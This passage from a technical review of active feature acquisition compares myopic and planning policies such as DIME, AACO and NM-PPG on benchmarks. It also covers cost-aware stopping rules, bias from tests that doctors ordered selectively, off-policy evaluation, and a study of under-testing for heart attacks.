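It is also $V_{\text{look}}-V_{\text{now}}$ for the earlier forecaster, who is scored by log loss. A perfectly trained DIME therefore calculates that forecaster's myopic value of information. Covert and colleagues' policy picks the same feature without calculating this value, because the feature that gives the lowest expected loss is also the one that reduces expected loss the most.

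As in estimating the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI), regression replaces an inner simulation. It averages over the unseen feature and the label without a model of how the feature behaves. If the loss is squared error instead of log loss, DIME's score becomes the expected reduction in variance, the same as the value of an input in the earlier estimation problems.

The identity fails if the predictor is inaccurate. Suppose it gives a 30% chance of disease before any test, when the correct figure is 20%, but gives the correct probability once it has seen any feature. Its initial loss is then 0.04 bits too high on average, which raises every feature's score by the same amount, so even a coin toss would score 0.04 bits. If the predictor is instead less accurate after seeing a feature, the score is too low. Gadgil and colleagues show that the error in the score is the predictor's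 average divergence from the correct probabilities before it sees the feature, minus its average divergence afterward. They keep every score between zero and the entropy of the current prediction to rule out impossible values.

### When the decision is whether to treat

A doctor isn't paid by log loss. Test A, described earlier, was informative but worth nothing to the doctor. The same problem arises with a single test given to different patients. The test in the table above, before subtracting its cost, is worth:

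| Probability of disease before the test | Value to the doctor | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 | 0.08 bits |
| 14.3% | 6.0 | 0.20 bits |
| 20% | 5.2 | 0.25 bits |
| 40% | 2.4 | 0.38 bits |
| 60% | 0 | 0.39 bits |

The test provides the most information about patients with a 60% probability of disease, but the doctor should treat them whatever the result. It is most valuable for patients at the treatment threshold of 14.3%, even though it provides half as much information about them.

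The AFA objective multiplies a feature's cost by $\alpha$, which under log loss is a number of bits per unit of cost. If the test costs 2, the doctor should use it for patients between 7.1% and 42.9%. No $\alpha$ produces that rule, because any $\alpha$ low enough for the program to test patients at 14.3% also makes it test those at 60%. This happens because the health value of a bit varies between patients. In this example, one bit is worth about 31 units at 14.3%, 21 at 20%, 6 at 40% and nothing at 60%. Gadgil and colleagues choose the equivalent setting in DIME by hand for each dataset, which is reasonable for tracing a curve of accuracy against cost but doesn't establish that any point on the curve is worth its cost.

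The solution is to measure the loss in the doctor's units. For each training case, the program would record which treatment the doctor would choose before and after seeing the feature, and how much better the second choice was for that patient. For the test in the example, this improvement averages 5.2 over all patients, which is the doctor's value of information. Costs and benefits are then in the same unit, so $\alpha$ is 1.

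DIME would need little change for this, because its value network can learn to predict the average of any quantity. The predictor should still train on log loss, since the doctor needs accurate probabilities to apply the treatment threshold. Covert and colleagues' method would need more work, because the loss would first have to be smoothed. A slight change in the predicted probability usually leaves the treatment the same, so the unsmoothed loss stays flat and can't guide changes to the policy.

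Aronsson and colleagues define the one-step benefit of a feature for any loss, so a method that uses error costs still counts as active feature acquisition in their sense. Turney, as well as Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich, built error costs into trees and searches long before these networks existed. Gadgil and colleagues cite a newer method, published in 2021 by Liyanage, Zois and Chelmis, that minimises the expected cost of misclassification at each step. DIME and the classification policies of Covert and colleagues train on log loss instead.

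Using the doctor's payoffs can nevertheless make a myopic program worse. The twenty weak tests in the earlier example were together worth 3.2 and cost 2, although none could change the treatment alone. With the doctor's payoffs, every test scores zero and the program stops immediately. These payoffs give the correct value of the next test if it is the last, but a program that may run twenty tests also needs to account for what the later ones could add. With log loss, each test scores about 0.01 bits, so a program with a low enough $\alpha$ would start testing. Entropy rewards partial progress, which may be part of why it works well in practice despite measuring the wrong thing.

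### Dividing by cost, and when to stop

With log loss, the classical rule picks the feature with the highest net value, $I-\alpha c$. DIME instead picks the feature with the highest ratio $I/c$, as Norton's trees did, and stops when no feature's ratio exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. According to *AFABench*, all the myopic methods in that benchmark also divide by cost.

If $\lambda$ equals $\alpha$, the two rules have the same stopping condition, because a feature provides more than $\lambda$ bits per unit of cost exactly when its net value is positive. The rules can still acquire features in different orders, so their total costs can differ.

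Take again the \$1 feature that provides 0.1 bits and the \$10 feature that provides 0.5, now with $\alpha$ at 0.02 bits per dollar. Subtraction picks the \$10 feature first and division the \$1 feature. Which does better depends on how the features overlap:

- If the \$10 feature already contains everything in the \$1 feature, subtraction buys only the first and nets 0.30 bits. Division buys both and nets 0.28.
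- If each feature independently either settles a yes-or-no question or shows nothing, with chances of 10% and 50%, division nets 0.35 bits and subtraction 0.34. The cheap feature sometimes makes the expensive one unnecessary.

Subtraction is always right if the program can acquire only one more feature. Division is natural under a hard budget, where the aim is to gain as much as possible within a fixed total. The theoretical argument for division relies on adaptive submodularity, a condition that Gadgil and colleagues acknowledge their problem does not meet.

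Other stopping rules are further from net value. One stops when the prediction is confident enough, for instance when its entropy falls below a limit. Gadgil and colleagues object that predictions for some patients remain uncertain after every test, so the program would run all the tests on the people they help least. The rule also treats the two kinds of error alike. When a run of the doctor's test cost 0.5, the best plan was to continue while the probability was between about 1.5% and 90%. An entropy limit that stops at 90% must also stop at 10%, where another run would be well worth its cost.

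When a label stays ambiguous however many features the program observes, Chattopadhyay and colleagues stop once the entropy has barely fallen over several steps. This rule predicts the value of the next feature from the value of the last few. It works if returns diminish steadily, but it would stop too early when two bits are informative only together, as in the exclusive-or puzzle.

Gadgil and colleagues tried three stopping rules with the same trained networks: a fixed budget, a confidence limit and the threshold $\lambda$. The threshold gave the best results. With it, DIME identified more than 90% of handwritten digits from an average of about 10 of their 784 pixels. On photographs of ten kinds of object, it reached nearly 97% accuracy with about 15 of 196 patches. It also beat every other method at predicting which emergency patients would need breathing support and which older people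 would soon develop dementia. Some of this advantage may come from the stopping rule, because the methods with a fixed budget could not adjust how much they acquired for each case.

The features in the two medical tasks also had different costs. For dementia, the cost was the time in seconds that each measurement takes, and for breathing support it was a physician's estimate of relative cost. With a fixed budget for every method, DIME still did much better than EDDI and a reinforcement-learning method. It did best when the true costs were used both in training and afterwards. Using them only after training was slightly better than ignoring them on the dementia task, and no better on the breathing support task.

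### New tasks and missing labels

A hospital that has trained one of these programs to predict heart attacks would have to train another to predict strokes. Kobayashi and colleagues avoid this by training a single model on many different prediction tasks, each with its own pattern of missing values. For a new task, the model receives a table of past patients, which may have gaps, and the known information about the current patient. It then outputs probabilities for the label and a choice of the next feature to acquire, without further training. Machine-learning researchers call this in-context learning, because everything specific to the task is in the input.

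The score is still one-step CMI, which the policy again learns from the loss of the next prediction. But DIME treats its predictor's probabilities as correct. This model is designed to make less certain predictions when the table is small, just as a doctor who had seen only twenty patients should be cautious about what a test result means.

Kobayashi and colleagues have to limit the policy to features with recorded values during training, because it can't learn from missing ones. They report that the model matched or beat methods trained separately for each task, especially when labels were scarce and many values were missing. They assume equal costs and a fixed number of features, so the model doesn't decide whether a feature is worth its cost. They also train a version that plans further ahead.

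In *Measure Less, Know More*, Jain, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) train an acquisition program without any labels. They start with a large pretrained model that converts all the measurements of a sample into a list of numbers, called its representation, which other programs can use for many purposes. The acquisition program is trained to approximate this full representation using only a few of the measurements. Its reward is based on how far the approximation is from the full representation, so it can learn before anyone has decided what to predict.

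If a later prediction and its loss both change smoothly with the representation, a small distance between two representations guarantees a small increase in loss. A choice between treating and not treating does not meet that condition because it switches abruptly at the threshold, so two very close representations can lead to different treatments.

Jain and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a program loses by choosing measurements before their values are known. In a simplified, linear setting, they compare an oracle with a policy that has less information. The oracle has every measurement in advance and picks whichever brings the representation closest to the full one. The other policy has all the relevant probabilities but only the measurements it has already acquired. Under strong assumptions about how the data arise, the average number of measurements on which the two disagree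 has an upper limit, which is lower when the measurements differ more clearly in importance. Since both policies look only one step ahead, the result does not limit what a program loses by failing to plan. The acquisition program uses reinforcement learning to look further ahead.

The score in this linear analysis also differs somewhat from a value of information because it treats a missing measurement as zero, even if the program could have predicted it. If one measurement is always 10, acquiring it may reduce the distance more than acquiring any other, so the policy could pick it first, even though a decision maker who already knew the value would gain nothing by observing it.

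## Learned policies that plan ahead, and how they compare

Suppose a machine comes in five equally common models and has five gauges, each equally likely to read high or low. In each machine, a high reading on one gauge means that the machine will fail, and the other four gauges are irrelevant. The model number shows which gauge matters. A correct prediction pays 1, and reading the model number or any one gauge costs 0.12.

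| Plan | Chance of a correct prediction | Cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess now | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Read one gauge | 60% | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Read the model number | 50% | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Read the model number and all five gauges | 100% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Read the model number, then the gauge that matters | 100% | 0.24 | 0.76 |

A program that looks one step ahead guesses immediately, because no single reading is worth its price. Valuing features in pairs solves the exclusive-or puzzle but does not help here. A guess based on the model number and any one gauge chosen in advance is right only 60% of the time, because which gauge is worth reading depends on the model.

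Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani describe three situations in which planning ahead helps. Some features are informative only together. Some, like the model number, show which other feature to acquire. Sometimes a cheap feature shows whether an expensive one is necessary. Not all learned methods that plan ahead can handle all three situations.

### Learning from the final score

Reinforcement learning treats acquisition as a game. The program loses $\alpha c_j$ points for each feature $j$ it acquires, then ends the game by making a prediction, for which it loses $\ell$ points. The total score is the AFA objective with its sign reversed, so a program that learns to maximize its average score has solved the original problem. Gabriel Dulac-Arnold and colleagues first trained a program this way in 2011.

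In a common version, deep Q-learning, a network estimates $Q(x_S,j)$, the total score to expect from acquiring feature $j$ now and playing as well as possible afterwards. After each acquisition, training moves the estimate towards

$$-\alpha c_j+\max_{j'}Q(x_{S\cup\{j\}},j'),$$

where $j'$ is the next feature or the decision to stop. This is the same recursion as before, with trial and error in place of an average over known probabilities. Janisch and colleagues train their program this way. GSMRL, a method that Yang Li and Junier Oliva published in 2021, instead adjusts the probability of each move directly, so that moves followed by better scores than expected become more likely.

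Either version could in principle discover the plan worth 0.76, but reading the model number has no immediate benefit. An untrained program that reads it and then tries a gauge at random is right 60% of the time and nets 0.36, less than it would get by guessing. The program therefore learns early on not to read the model number. To discover the better plan, it has to keep reading the number despite the low scores until it has learned which gauge goes with which model. With hundreds of features, it may never learn this.

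Researchers call this a sparse reward, because the only reward that reflects a feature's usefulness comes at the end. That reward is also noisy, since a lucky guess gives credit to every feature acquired along the way, including useless ones. And it depends on the predictor, which in many of these methods is still being trained. According to *AFABench*, one method, opportunistic learning, originally wasted most of its training time waiting for its predictor to improve. Another, JAFA, often became less accurate when joint training of its policy and predictor began.

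One remedy is reward shaping, which rewards the program during the game as well as at the end. ODIN, a method from 2019, gives a reward after each acquisition equal to the probability that the predictor now assigns to the true label, minus a penalty for cost. These extra rewards can change which plan earns the most. Suppose the machine also has a vibration sensor that is right 90% of the time, and the program may acquire any two features for free. After the sensor reading, an accurate predictor gives the true answer a probability of $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$ on average. The sensor followed by the model number therefore earns 0.82 twice, or 1.64. The model number followed by the right gauge earns 0.5 and then 1, or 1.5. The program learns to start with the sensor and is right 90% of the time, although starting with the model number and then reading the right gauge would have made it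 right every time.

Rewarding only the improvement at each step would avoid this distortion, since the improvements add up to the final probability minus the starting one. Opportunistic learning comes close to this, but it rewards the size of each change in the prediction regardless of direction, so a prediction that swings back and forth receives more reward than one that settles. Its rewards are also never negative, so they give the program no incentive to stop. GSMRL adds rewards for the information that each feature is estimated to provide. Aronsson and colleagues warn that shaping makes the reward less sparse but can make the policy more myopic.

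### Valuing features in groups

A second family of methods avoids trial and error by looking for the best fixed group of further features to acquire. AACO, which Michael Valancius, Maxwell Lennon and Junier Oliva published in 2024, works as follows:

1. Find the training cases that most resemble the present one on the features already known.
2. Draw a large random sample of possible groups of further features. For each group, use the similar cases to estimate the average loss after acquiring all of it, and add the group's cost.
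3. If acquiring nothing has the lowest total, stop and predict.
4. Otherwise acquire one feature from the best group, and start again.

This works for the exclusive-or puzzle, because the two bits form a group that is worth more than it costs. In general, though, the value of the best fixed group is only a lower limit on what the program could achieve. A program that adapts could always acquire the whole group regardless of what it finds, so its best plan is worth at least as much. For two features, let $Q(x_a,b)$ be the expected payoff of acquiring $b$ after feature $a$ has turned out to be $x_a$. Then

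$$\mathbb{E}_{x_a}\Big[\max_b Q(x_a,b)\Big]\ \ge\ \max_b\,\mathbb{E}_{x_a}\big[Q(x_a,b)\big].$$

The program picks the second feature after seeing the first on the left side, and before seeing it on the right. This is another case of Good's theorem. The difference between the two sides is the value of seeing the first feature before choosing the second.

The gap is zero for the exclusive-or bits, because the second feature to acquire is always the other bit. In the machine example, the gap is the entire gain over guessing, because no fixed group of readings nets as much as the 0.50 from guessing. AACO would therefore guess immediately. If it already had the model number, it would read the right gauge, because it recalculates after every feature. Recalculating lets AACO do better than its own group values suggest, but does not lead it to acquire the model number in the first place.

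Comparing thousands of groups for every case is slow. Huang, Dinh and Oliva (2025), in *Information Templates*, instead prepare a short list of useful groups, or templates, during training. Their search begins with random groups and keeps those that together serve the training cases best. It then adds altered copies, from which it has dropped some features, along with new random groups, and repeats. For a new case, the program picks the template with the lowest estimated loss plus remaining cost, acquires the cheapest missing feature in it, and chooses again. The shorter list lowers the limit further:

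$$\text{best adaptive plan}\ \ge\ \text{best fixed group}\ \ge\ \text{best template}.$$

The search scores a list by how well its best template does on each training case, and it uses the right answer to pick that template. This makes the score too high, since if two useless templates always led to opposite predictions, one of them would be right every time. A second stage of training partly corrects for this by training a network to pick the template using only the features acquired so far.

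In return, a short list is easy to read. Huang and colleagues applied the method to faults in car engines. The program started with fuel consumption, and in 54% of cases it then needed only the carbon monoxide level in the exhaust. Five such rules covered nearly every engine. Decision trees distilled from their policies earned higher rewards than trees of similar size trained by reinforcement learning.

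SEFA, the method in Norcliffe and colleagues' paper on stochastic encodings, also looks for features that are useful jointly, but does not search for a best group. It simulates ways the incomplete case might turn out and scores each feature by its influence on the prediction across those simulations. An idealised rule of this kind would score a feature by how much information it adds once all the others are known. For the machine, the model number then scores 0.83 bits and each gauge 0.2, so the program would correctly read the model number first.

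The same rule fails when features overlap. If a hospital has two identical tests, each adds nothing once the other's result is known, so both score zero even if either alone would settle the diagnosis. This way of approximating a plan also ignores what the features cost, which is why Aronsson and colleagues call it naive.

### Gradients through the whole path

The training records for an AFA program contain the value of every feature, so the program can compute what would have happened if it had acquired a different one. A robot that learns by trial and error has no such record of what would have happened if it had turned left instead of right. Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani use these complete records in a method called non-myopic pathwise policy gradients, or NM-PPG.

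Like the methods of Covert and colleagues and of Ghosh and Lan, NM-PPG trains on mixtures of features. But those methods smooth only one choice at a time, while NM-PPG smooths every choice along the path, including the decision to stop. If $q_t$ is the weight on stopping at step $t$ and $s_t$ is the weight on reaching that step, then $s_0=1$ and $s_{t+1}=s_t(1-q_t)$. The total to minimise for one case is

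$$\sum_{t<T}s_t\big[q_t\,\ell_t+(1-q_t)\,\alpha c_t\big]+s_T\,\ell_T,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss from predicting at step $t$, $c_t$ is the cost of the next feature, and $T$ is the last possible step. Training can then calculate how a small change in the first choice would affect the final loss through every choice in between. A single pass forwards and backwards along the path is enough, so the computation grows in proportion to the path's length. Starting a separate calculation at every step would make it grow with the square of the length.

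As in Ghosh and Lan's method, the predictor receives whole features, and the mixtures only determine how to adjust the policy. The adjustments are therefore slightly biased, but they varied much less from one batch of cases to the next than those of standard reinforcement learning. The mixtures start well blended and sharpen in five stages, because sharp mixtures make the adjustments noisier while the program still gives several options similar probabilities.

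NM-PPG still has to explore, because a greater weight on the model number lowers the final loss only if the next choice already depends on that number. The method therefore rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied during training. Of the three components that Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani tried removing, this reward made the most difference, particularly on a dataset that works much like the machine.

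### A dataset built to reward planning

That dataset is CUBE-NM, which *AFABench* introduced. Each case belongs to one of eight classes and has $n$ blocks of ten features, but only one block is active. In the active block, three neighbouring features carry a binary code for the class, and the position of the code also depends on the class. The other features in that block, and all features in the other blocks, read 0.5. A separate context feature identifies the active block but carries no information about the class.

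The best policy acquires the context feature first, then an average of 2.25 features from the active block. The first feature from that block identifies the class with probability 1/8. With probability 2/8 it leaves two classes, which one more feature separates, and with probability 5/8 it leaves five classes, which take another 1.6 features on average to separate. Including the context feature, the policy acquires 3.25 features on average, regardless of the number of blocks.

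The one-step rule gives the context feature a score of zero. It checks a position in one block after another, and a reading of 0.5 may mean either that the block is inactive or that the class has no digit there. On average it needs $13(2n+1)/16$ features:

| Blocks | One-step rule | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.44 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 4.06 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 5.69 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 8.94 | 3.25 |

(The paper matches the figures to the wrong policies in two sentences, one about one block and the other about three, but the order given here follows the theorem and its proof.) With a single block, the context is useless and the one-step rule is nearly optimal. The benefit of planning grows with each added block.

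These figures are for exact probabilities and noiseless features. The trained programs had to learn from 600 cases with five blocks, and most did not learn the plan. Of the four methods examined with a fixed budget, only opportunistic learning regularly acquired the context feature, though not always first, and it did best at small budgets. JAFA, also trained by reinforcement learning, never acquired it. AACO did better than the one-step methods, even though it provably never starts with the context feature. Covert and colleagues' policy sometimes acquired it, which a perfectly trained one-step policy would not. *AFABench* attributes this to unstable training.

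Reinforcement learning did far better in a later version of the test. Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani used 7,000 training cases, added some noise, and split the context into five indicators costing 0.2 each, against 1 for any other feature. They scored each method by its average accuracy over a range of costs. With the lower noise level and a soft budget, GSMRL scored 0.997, NM-PPG 0.995, SEFA 0.988 and opportunistic learning 0.986, while AACO scored 0.549 and the three one-step methods between 0.43 and 0.47. The two tests differ in several ways, but the contrast suggests that a shortage of data may explain part of the earlier trouble with reinforcement learning. AACO's low score and SEFA's high one are what we would expect from the machine example.

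### Results on real data

On the real datasets in *AFABench*, looking one step ahead was often good enough. With a soft budget, DIME, EDDI and the policy from Covert and colleagues were frequently among the best methods. EDDI, which simulates unseen features, did almost as well as the other two, although it had done poorly in earlier comparisons. Here it used a more accurate predictor to judge its simulated values, which usually helped.

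AACO had a clear advantage on small images of clothing and on data from an HIV drug trial. The reinforcement-learning methods generally did not match it, except that JAFA did well at predicting deaths in intensive care. Their results also varied widely between runs, most of all for the version of ODIN that trains partly on simulated cases.

With a hard budget, even choosing features case by case was sometimes unnecessary. A method that acquires the same features for everyone ranked among the best at predicting diabetes, deaths in intensive care and responses to a bank's marketing. It was much worse on the HIV trial and the clothing images. But AACO acquired features in nearly the same order for every patient in the HIV trial, so its good results there may come more from a well-chosen order than from adapting to each patient.

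*AFABench* concludes that planning helps little on many real datasets, but its results alone cannot establish that. Nobody knows the best policy for a real dataset, so when a planning method does not perform best, there may be no better policy to find, or the method may have missed it. The benchmark mostly used each method's published settings and gave every reinforcement-learning method the same amount of training, which is fair but may leave some of them badly tuned.

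NM-PPG's results help to separate the two explanations, because it reliably finds the plan when there is one. Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani compared it with seven other methods on four synthetic datasets, all built to reward planning, and eight real ones. The scores are again averages over a range of costs, so a difference of 0.01 is about one percentage point of accuracy (or of F1, a related measure, where some classes are rare):

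| Method | Synthetic, soft budget | Real, soft budget | Synthetic, hard budget | Real, hard budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NM-PPG | 0.894 | 0.705 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| GSMRL | 0.895 | 0.687 | 0.664 | 0.674 |
| Opportunistic learning | 0.876 | 0.623 | 0.597 | 0.594 |
| SEFA | 0.873 | 0.623 | 0.647 | 0.653 |
| AACO | 0.657 | 0.628 | 0.443 | 0.629 |
| Covert and colleagues (one step) | 0.664 | 0.682 | 0.480 | 0.686 |
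| Ghosh and Lan (one step) | 0.596 | 0.675 | 0.436 | 0.681 |
| DIME (one step) | 0.583 | 0.675 | 0.453 | 0.671 |

On the synthetic data, NM-PPG beats the best one-step method by 0.23 with a soft budget and 0.19 with a hard one, but GSMRL does equally well. On the real data with a hard budget, NM-PPG's lead over Covert and colleagues' policy is 0.003, no more than the variation between runs. Because NM-PPG can plan and still gained almost nothing, this result is better evidence than AFABench's that planning helps little on these datasets, at least when every case gets the same budget.

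With a soft budget, NM-PPG's lead on real data is 0.023. It beat all three one-step methods on seven of the eight datasets, by between 0.005 and 0.029, and lost to one of them on the diabetes data. Some of this lead may come from better stopping decisions. NM-PPG learns to stop when further features are no longer worth their cost, whereas Covert and colleagues' policy has no stopping rule, so Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani made it stop once its prediction was confident enough. DIME compares information with cost before continuing, but only for the next feature, and it trails by 0.030. Under a hard budget there is no stopping decision, and most of the lead disappears. *AFABench* suggests that hard budgets also narrow the gap because a good plan for a difficult case may need more features than the budget allows.

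NM-PPG's advantage over the other planning methods is clearest where there are many features. On handwritten digits, where each of 784 pixels is a feature, it scored 0.707 with a soft budget, against 0.652 for GSMRL and 0.389 for opportunistic learning. Covert and colleagues' policy, which does not plan, scored 0.698. NM-PPG and that policy took a similar time to train on most datasets, and NM-PPG was faster on the images, although DIME trained faster than either on every dataset.

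Rankings of the other methods change from study to study. On the clothing images, AACO beat the one-step methods in AFABench but scored 0.604 in the later comparison, where they scored 0.653 to 0.662. Huang and colleagues report that templates reached higher accuracy with fewer features than AACO, SEFA, DIME and a fixed order on most of six datasets, one synthetic and five real. They left out reinforcement learning, partly because earlier papers had found that AACO, SEFA and DIME matched or beat it. However, in Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani's tests, the reinforcement learning method GSMRL did better on average than all three.

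Each new method performs best in its own inventors' tests. AFABench introduced no new method, which makes its rankings more neutral, though both inventors of NM-PPG worked on it. The two inventors chose NM-PPG's settings partly by dataset, and say they also tuned the rival methods on validation data, starting from the published settings. No independent team has yet repeated the comparison with NM-PPG included.

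Most of these experiments also give every feature the same cost. This leaves out one situation in which planning should help, where a cheap feature can show whether an expensive one is necessary. The main experiments in AFABench and all the benchmark comparisons of templates use equal costs, and only two of the eight real datasets in the NM-PPG study have unequal costs. AFABench does include a synthetic dataset in which every useful feature has a copy at twice the cost. Of the four methods examined on it, only opportunistic learning consistently avoided the expensive copies at every budget.

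### Do screening tests guide later ones?

The two real datasets with unequal costs are medical, and Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani use them, along with one on breast cancer, to argue that planning matters in medicine. They report that NM-PPG began with screening measurements that had no immediate predictive value and used the results to choose later tests:

| Prediction | NM-PPG starts with | What it does next | Covert and colleagues' policy |
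|---|---|---|---|
| Death within ten years | Serum protein | Urine tests, potassium, sodium and others, depending on the patient | Usually potassium, then stops |
| Diabetes | Age | Triglycerides, for some patients only | Triglycerides, then usually stops |
| Subtype of breast cancer | Activity of the gene GATA3 | One of several other genes, depending on the result | EGFR, then a largely fixed sequence |

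These paths show that the policy adapts to each patient. They are weaker evidence that it plans ahead, because a measurement that guides later tests can also be informative by itself. For example, age is a well-known risk factor for diabetes, and GATA3 is an established marker of some of the breast cancer subtypes that the program has to distinguish. We would need the one-step scores of such measurements to show that they are useless on their own, because the order in which the program acquires them is not enough to show this.

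Cost may also explain the diabetes result. Age is much cheaper to obtain than a triglyceride test, but Covert and colleagues' policy ignores cost. A one-step program that considered cost might also start with age. Still, ignoring cost did not hurt the policy much, since it scored 0.557 on the diabetes data with a soft budget, against 0.545 for NM-PPG.

For breast cancer, where every measurement cost the same, NM-PPG identified about 68% of subtypes correctly, compared with 57% for Covert and colleagues' policy at a similar average cost. Over the whole range of costs, though, NM-PPG scored 0.701 and DIME 0.693, a gap well within the variation between runs. Because DIME looks only one step ahead, much of NM-PPG's advantage over Covert and colleagues' policy probably has causes other than planning.

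A cleaner test would change only how far ahead a program plans. Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani describe a version of their method with an adjustable planning depth. It could be run at one step and at the full length of the path, with the same prices and the same way of learning to stop. They use this version to compare methods in theory but don't include it in their experiments.

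## What learned policies assume about data and costs

Aronsson and colleagues write that most active feature acquisition (AFA) methods learn from complete records and count feature costs only once the program is in use. Hospital records, however, contain results only for the tests that doctors had a reason to order.

### Tests that nobody ordered

Suppose that half of a clinic's patients report pain. The disease is present in 35% of these patients and 5% of the others, or 20% overall. Doctors have ordered the usual test (sensitivity 90%, specificity 80%) for 90% of the patients with pain and 10% of those without. The records show which patients turned out to be sick, whether or not they were tested. The clinic wants to know what would happen if it tested everyone and treated those who tested positive.

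The average loss from wrong treatment would be 2.80. If the clinic tested nobody and treated everyone with pain, it would be 4.75. Three common shortcuts get this wrong:

| Method | Estimated loss | Apparent gain from testing |
|---|---|---|
| True figures | 2.80 | 1.95 |
| Use only the patients who had the test | 3.28 | 2.87 |
| Where the result is missing, decide without it | 3.32 | 1.43 |
| Where the result is missing, fill in the average result | 4.04 | 0.71 |

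The first shortcut overestimates the test's value because nine in ten of the tested patients had pain, and the test is more useful for them. If the test cost 2, using this estimate would mean testing everyone, although the true gain is less than the cost. The second, called blocking, treats half of the patients as if the test were unavailable. The third gives every untested patient the same result, which gives the program no information. Von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues (2023) report in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings* that earlier AFA papers used blocking and average values without correcting for the bias.

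One correction is to weight each tested patient by the inverse of their chance of having had the test. If $R_i$ is 1 when patient $i$ had the test and 0 otherwise, $\pi(x_i)$ is the chance of a test for patients like them, and $\ell_i$ is their loss under the new policy, the estimate is

$$\hat J=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{R_i}{\pi(x_i)}\,\ell_i.$$

Each tested patient with pain then counts as 1.11 patients and each one without pain as 10, and the estimate returns to 2.80. But the estimate is noisier, because a tenth of the tested patients carry half of the weight. If doctors had never tested anyone without pain, there would be no tested patients to represent that group.

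The weights also work only if the records contain whatever the doctors used to decide whom to test. Statisticians call values "missing at random" if observed data explain why they are missing, as pain does here. If doctors also tested patients who looked pale, and nobody wrote that down, the values are "missing not at random", and weighting by pain leaves a bias.

The same conditions matter for training. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that a program can estimate a feature's CMI from the patients who have that feature recorded,

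$$I(y;x_j\mid x_S)=I(y;x_j\mid x_S,R_j=1),$$

if values are missing at random, measuring a feature does not affect the label, and every kind of patient has some chance of having the feature measured. They give the example of chest pain, where guidelines put basic laboratory tests before imaging. A program that ignores this tends to reproduce the old ordering habits and to misjudge its own uncertainty.

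### Testing a new policy on old records

Von Kleist and colleagues study when a hospital can predict how well a new acquisition policy will perform without trying it on patients. The answer depends mainly on the assumptions that past test orders depended only on recorded information and that a test does not change the patient's condition or later measurements.

| What holds | Method | Records that the weighted version can use |
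|---|---|---|
| Only recorded information mattered | Offline reinforcement learning | Those where the doctor made the same choices as the policy |
| Tests do not change the patient | Missing-data methods | Complete ones |
| Both | "Semi-offline" reinforcement learning | Those with at least the tests that the policy wants |
| Neither | None | None |

Suppose a doctor could have measured a patient on two days but did so only on the second. Offline reinforcement learning can use this record only for a policy that also skips the first day and measures on the second. The weighted missing-data method cannot use it because the first measurement is missing. The semi-offline method can use it for that same policy and, by hiding the second result, for one that never measures. This method lets the program explore the measurements in the record, blocks the rest, and then corrects for the blocking.

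The correction can use weights, a model that predicts the policy's future cost, or both. The combined version is doubly robust, meaning that with enough data it gives the right answer if either the weights or the cost model is right.

Von Kleist and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data, where they knew the true answers. When both assumptions held, the semi-offline estimates were close to the true answers, while blocking, using average values and using only complete cases gave biased estimates. When measuring changed the patient, only offline reinforcement learning came close to the true answers. In one experiment, only 7 records in 100,000 were complete, and no weighted estimate worked for a policy that acquires every feature.

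A companion paper, *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings* (von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues, 2023), covers features that do not change over time. Its methods work even if the records do not show the order of the tests. They also gave accurate estimates on two real datasets, though the researchers had deleted the values and so knew the pattern of missing data. The semi-offline method's advantage nearly vanished for a policy that acquired each costly feature 90% of the time, because such a policy needs almost complete records. The methods are therefore most useful to a hospital that wants to test less than it does now.

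### Who should have a heart-attack test?

Doctors often know things about their patients that are not recorded in the data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer faced this problem in their study of heart-attack testing, which covered 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a stress test or cardiac catheterization (an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries) in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients went on to have a blockage treated.

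Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on 16,405 characteristics, such as past diagnoses and laboratory results, to predict which tests would lead to treatment, and used it to sort other patients by risk. Testing cost \$89,714 per year of life gained from the treatments that followed, which looks acceptable, but the cost was \$1,352,466 for the fifth of tested patients at lowest predicted risk and \$46,017 for the fifth at highest risk. About 62% of the tests cost more than \$150,000 per year of life.

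Under-testing was harder to establish because nobody knows what the missing tests would have found. If the model's predictions were right for untested patients, testing those at high risk would have produced about 2,738 positive results, which is implausible because it is ten times the 266 that doctors found in the same group. When the researchers added electrocardiograms, which the doctors had seen but the model had not been given, the predicted risk fell for all the highest-risk untested patients. The doctors had used information that was missing from the main records, so filling in the missing results with the model's predictions would have greatly exaggerated the doctors' mistakes.

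The researchers therefore looked at what happened to the untested patients over the next 30 days. Among those whose predicted risk matched that of the top tenth of tested patients, 15.6% had a serious heart problem or died. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test at 2%. Among high-risk patients who had neither the test nor an electrocardiogram, the rate was 4.3%. Frailty is unlikely to explain why these patients went untested, because doctors who recognised the danger but thought a patient too frail for treatment would still have ordered an electrocardiogram, which is cheap and harmless.

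They also compared shifts, since some emergency teams test more than others. Patients who arrived during high-testing shifts did no better on average, but high-risk patients died less often. Their death rate over the following year was about 2.5 percentage points lower than on low-testing shifts, a reduction of roughly a third. This is the strongest evidence of under-testing because it does not depend on the model being right about any individual. The comparison cannot show whether a test would help patients whom even the teams that test the most leave untested.

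The extent of the under-testing is much less certain than its existence. Depending on which patients benefit, the hospital should have increased the number of tests by between 15.6% and 99.5%. The study also covers only a single decision about whether to test, so it does not show that a learned policy could choose a sequence of tests better than the doctors.

### Information that only looks valuable

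Good's theorem relies on the decision maker's own probabilities, and a trained program's can be wrong. Let $\hat a_0$ be the action the program would take without the test, and $\hat a(z)$ its action after result $z$. What patients actually gain is

$$\sum_{\theta,z}p(\theta,z)\,\big[u(\hat a(z),\theta)-u(\hat a_0,\theta)\big],$$

where $p$ is the true distribution, and this can be below zero.

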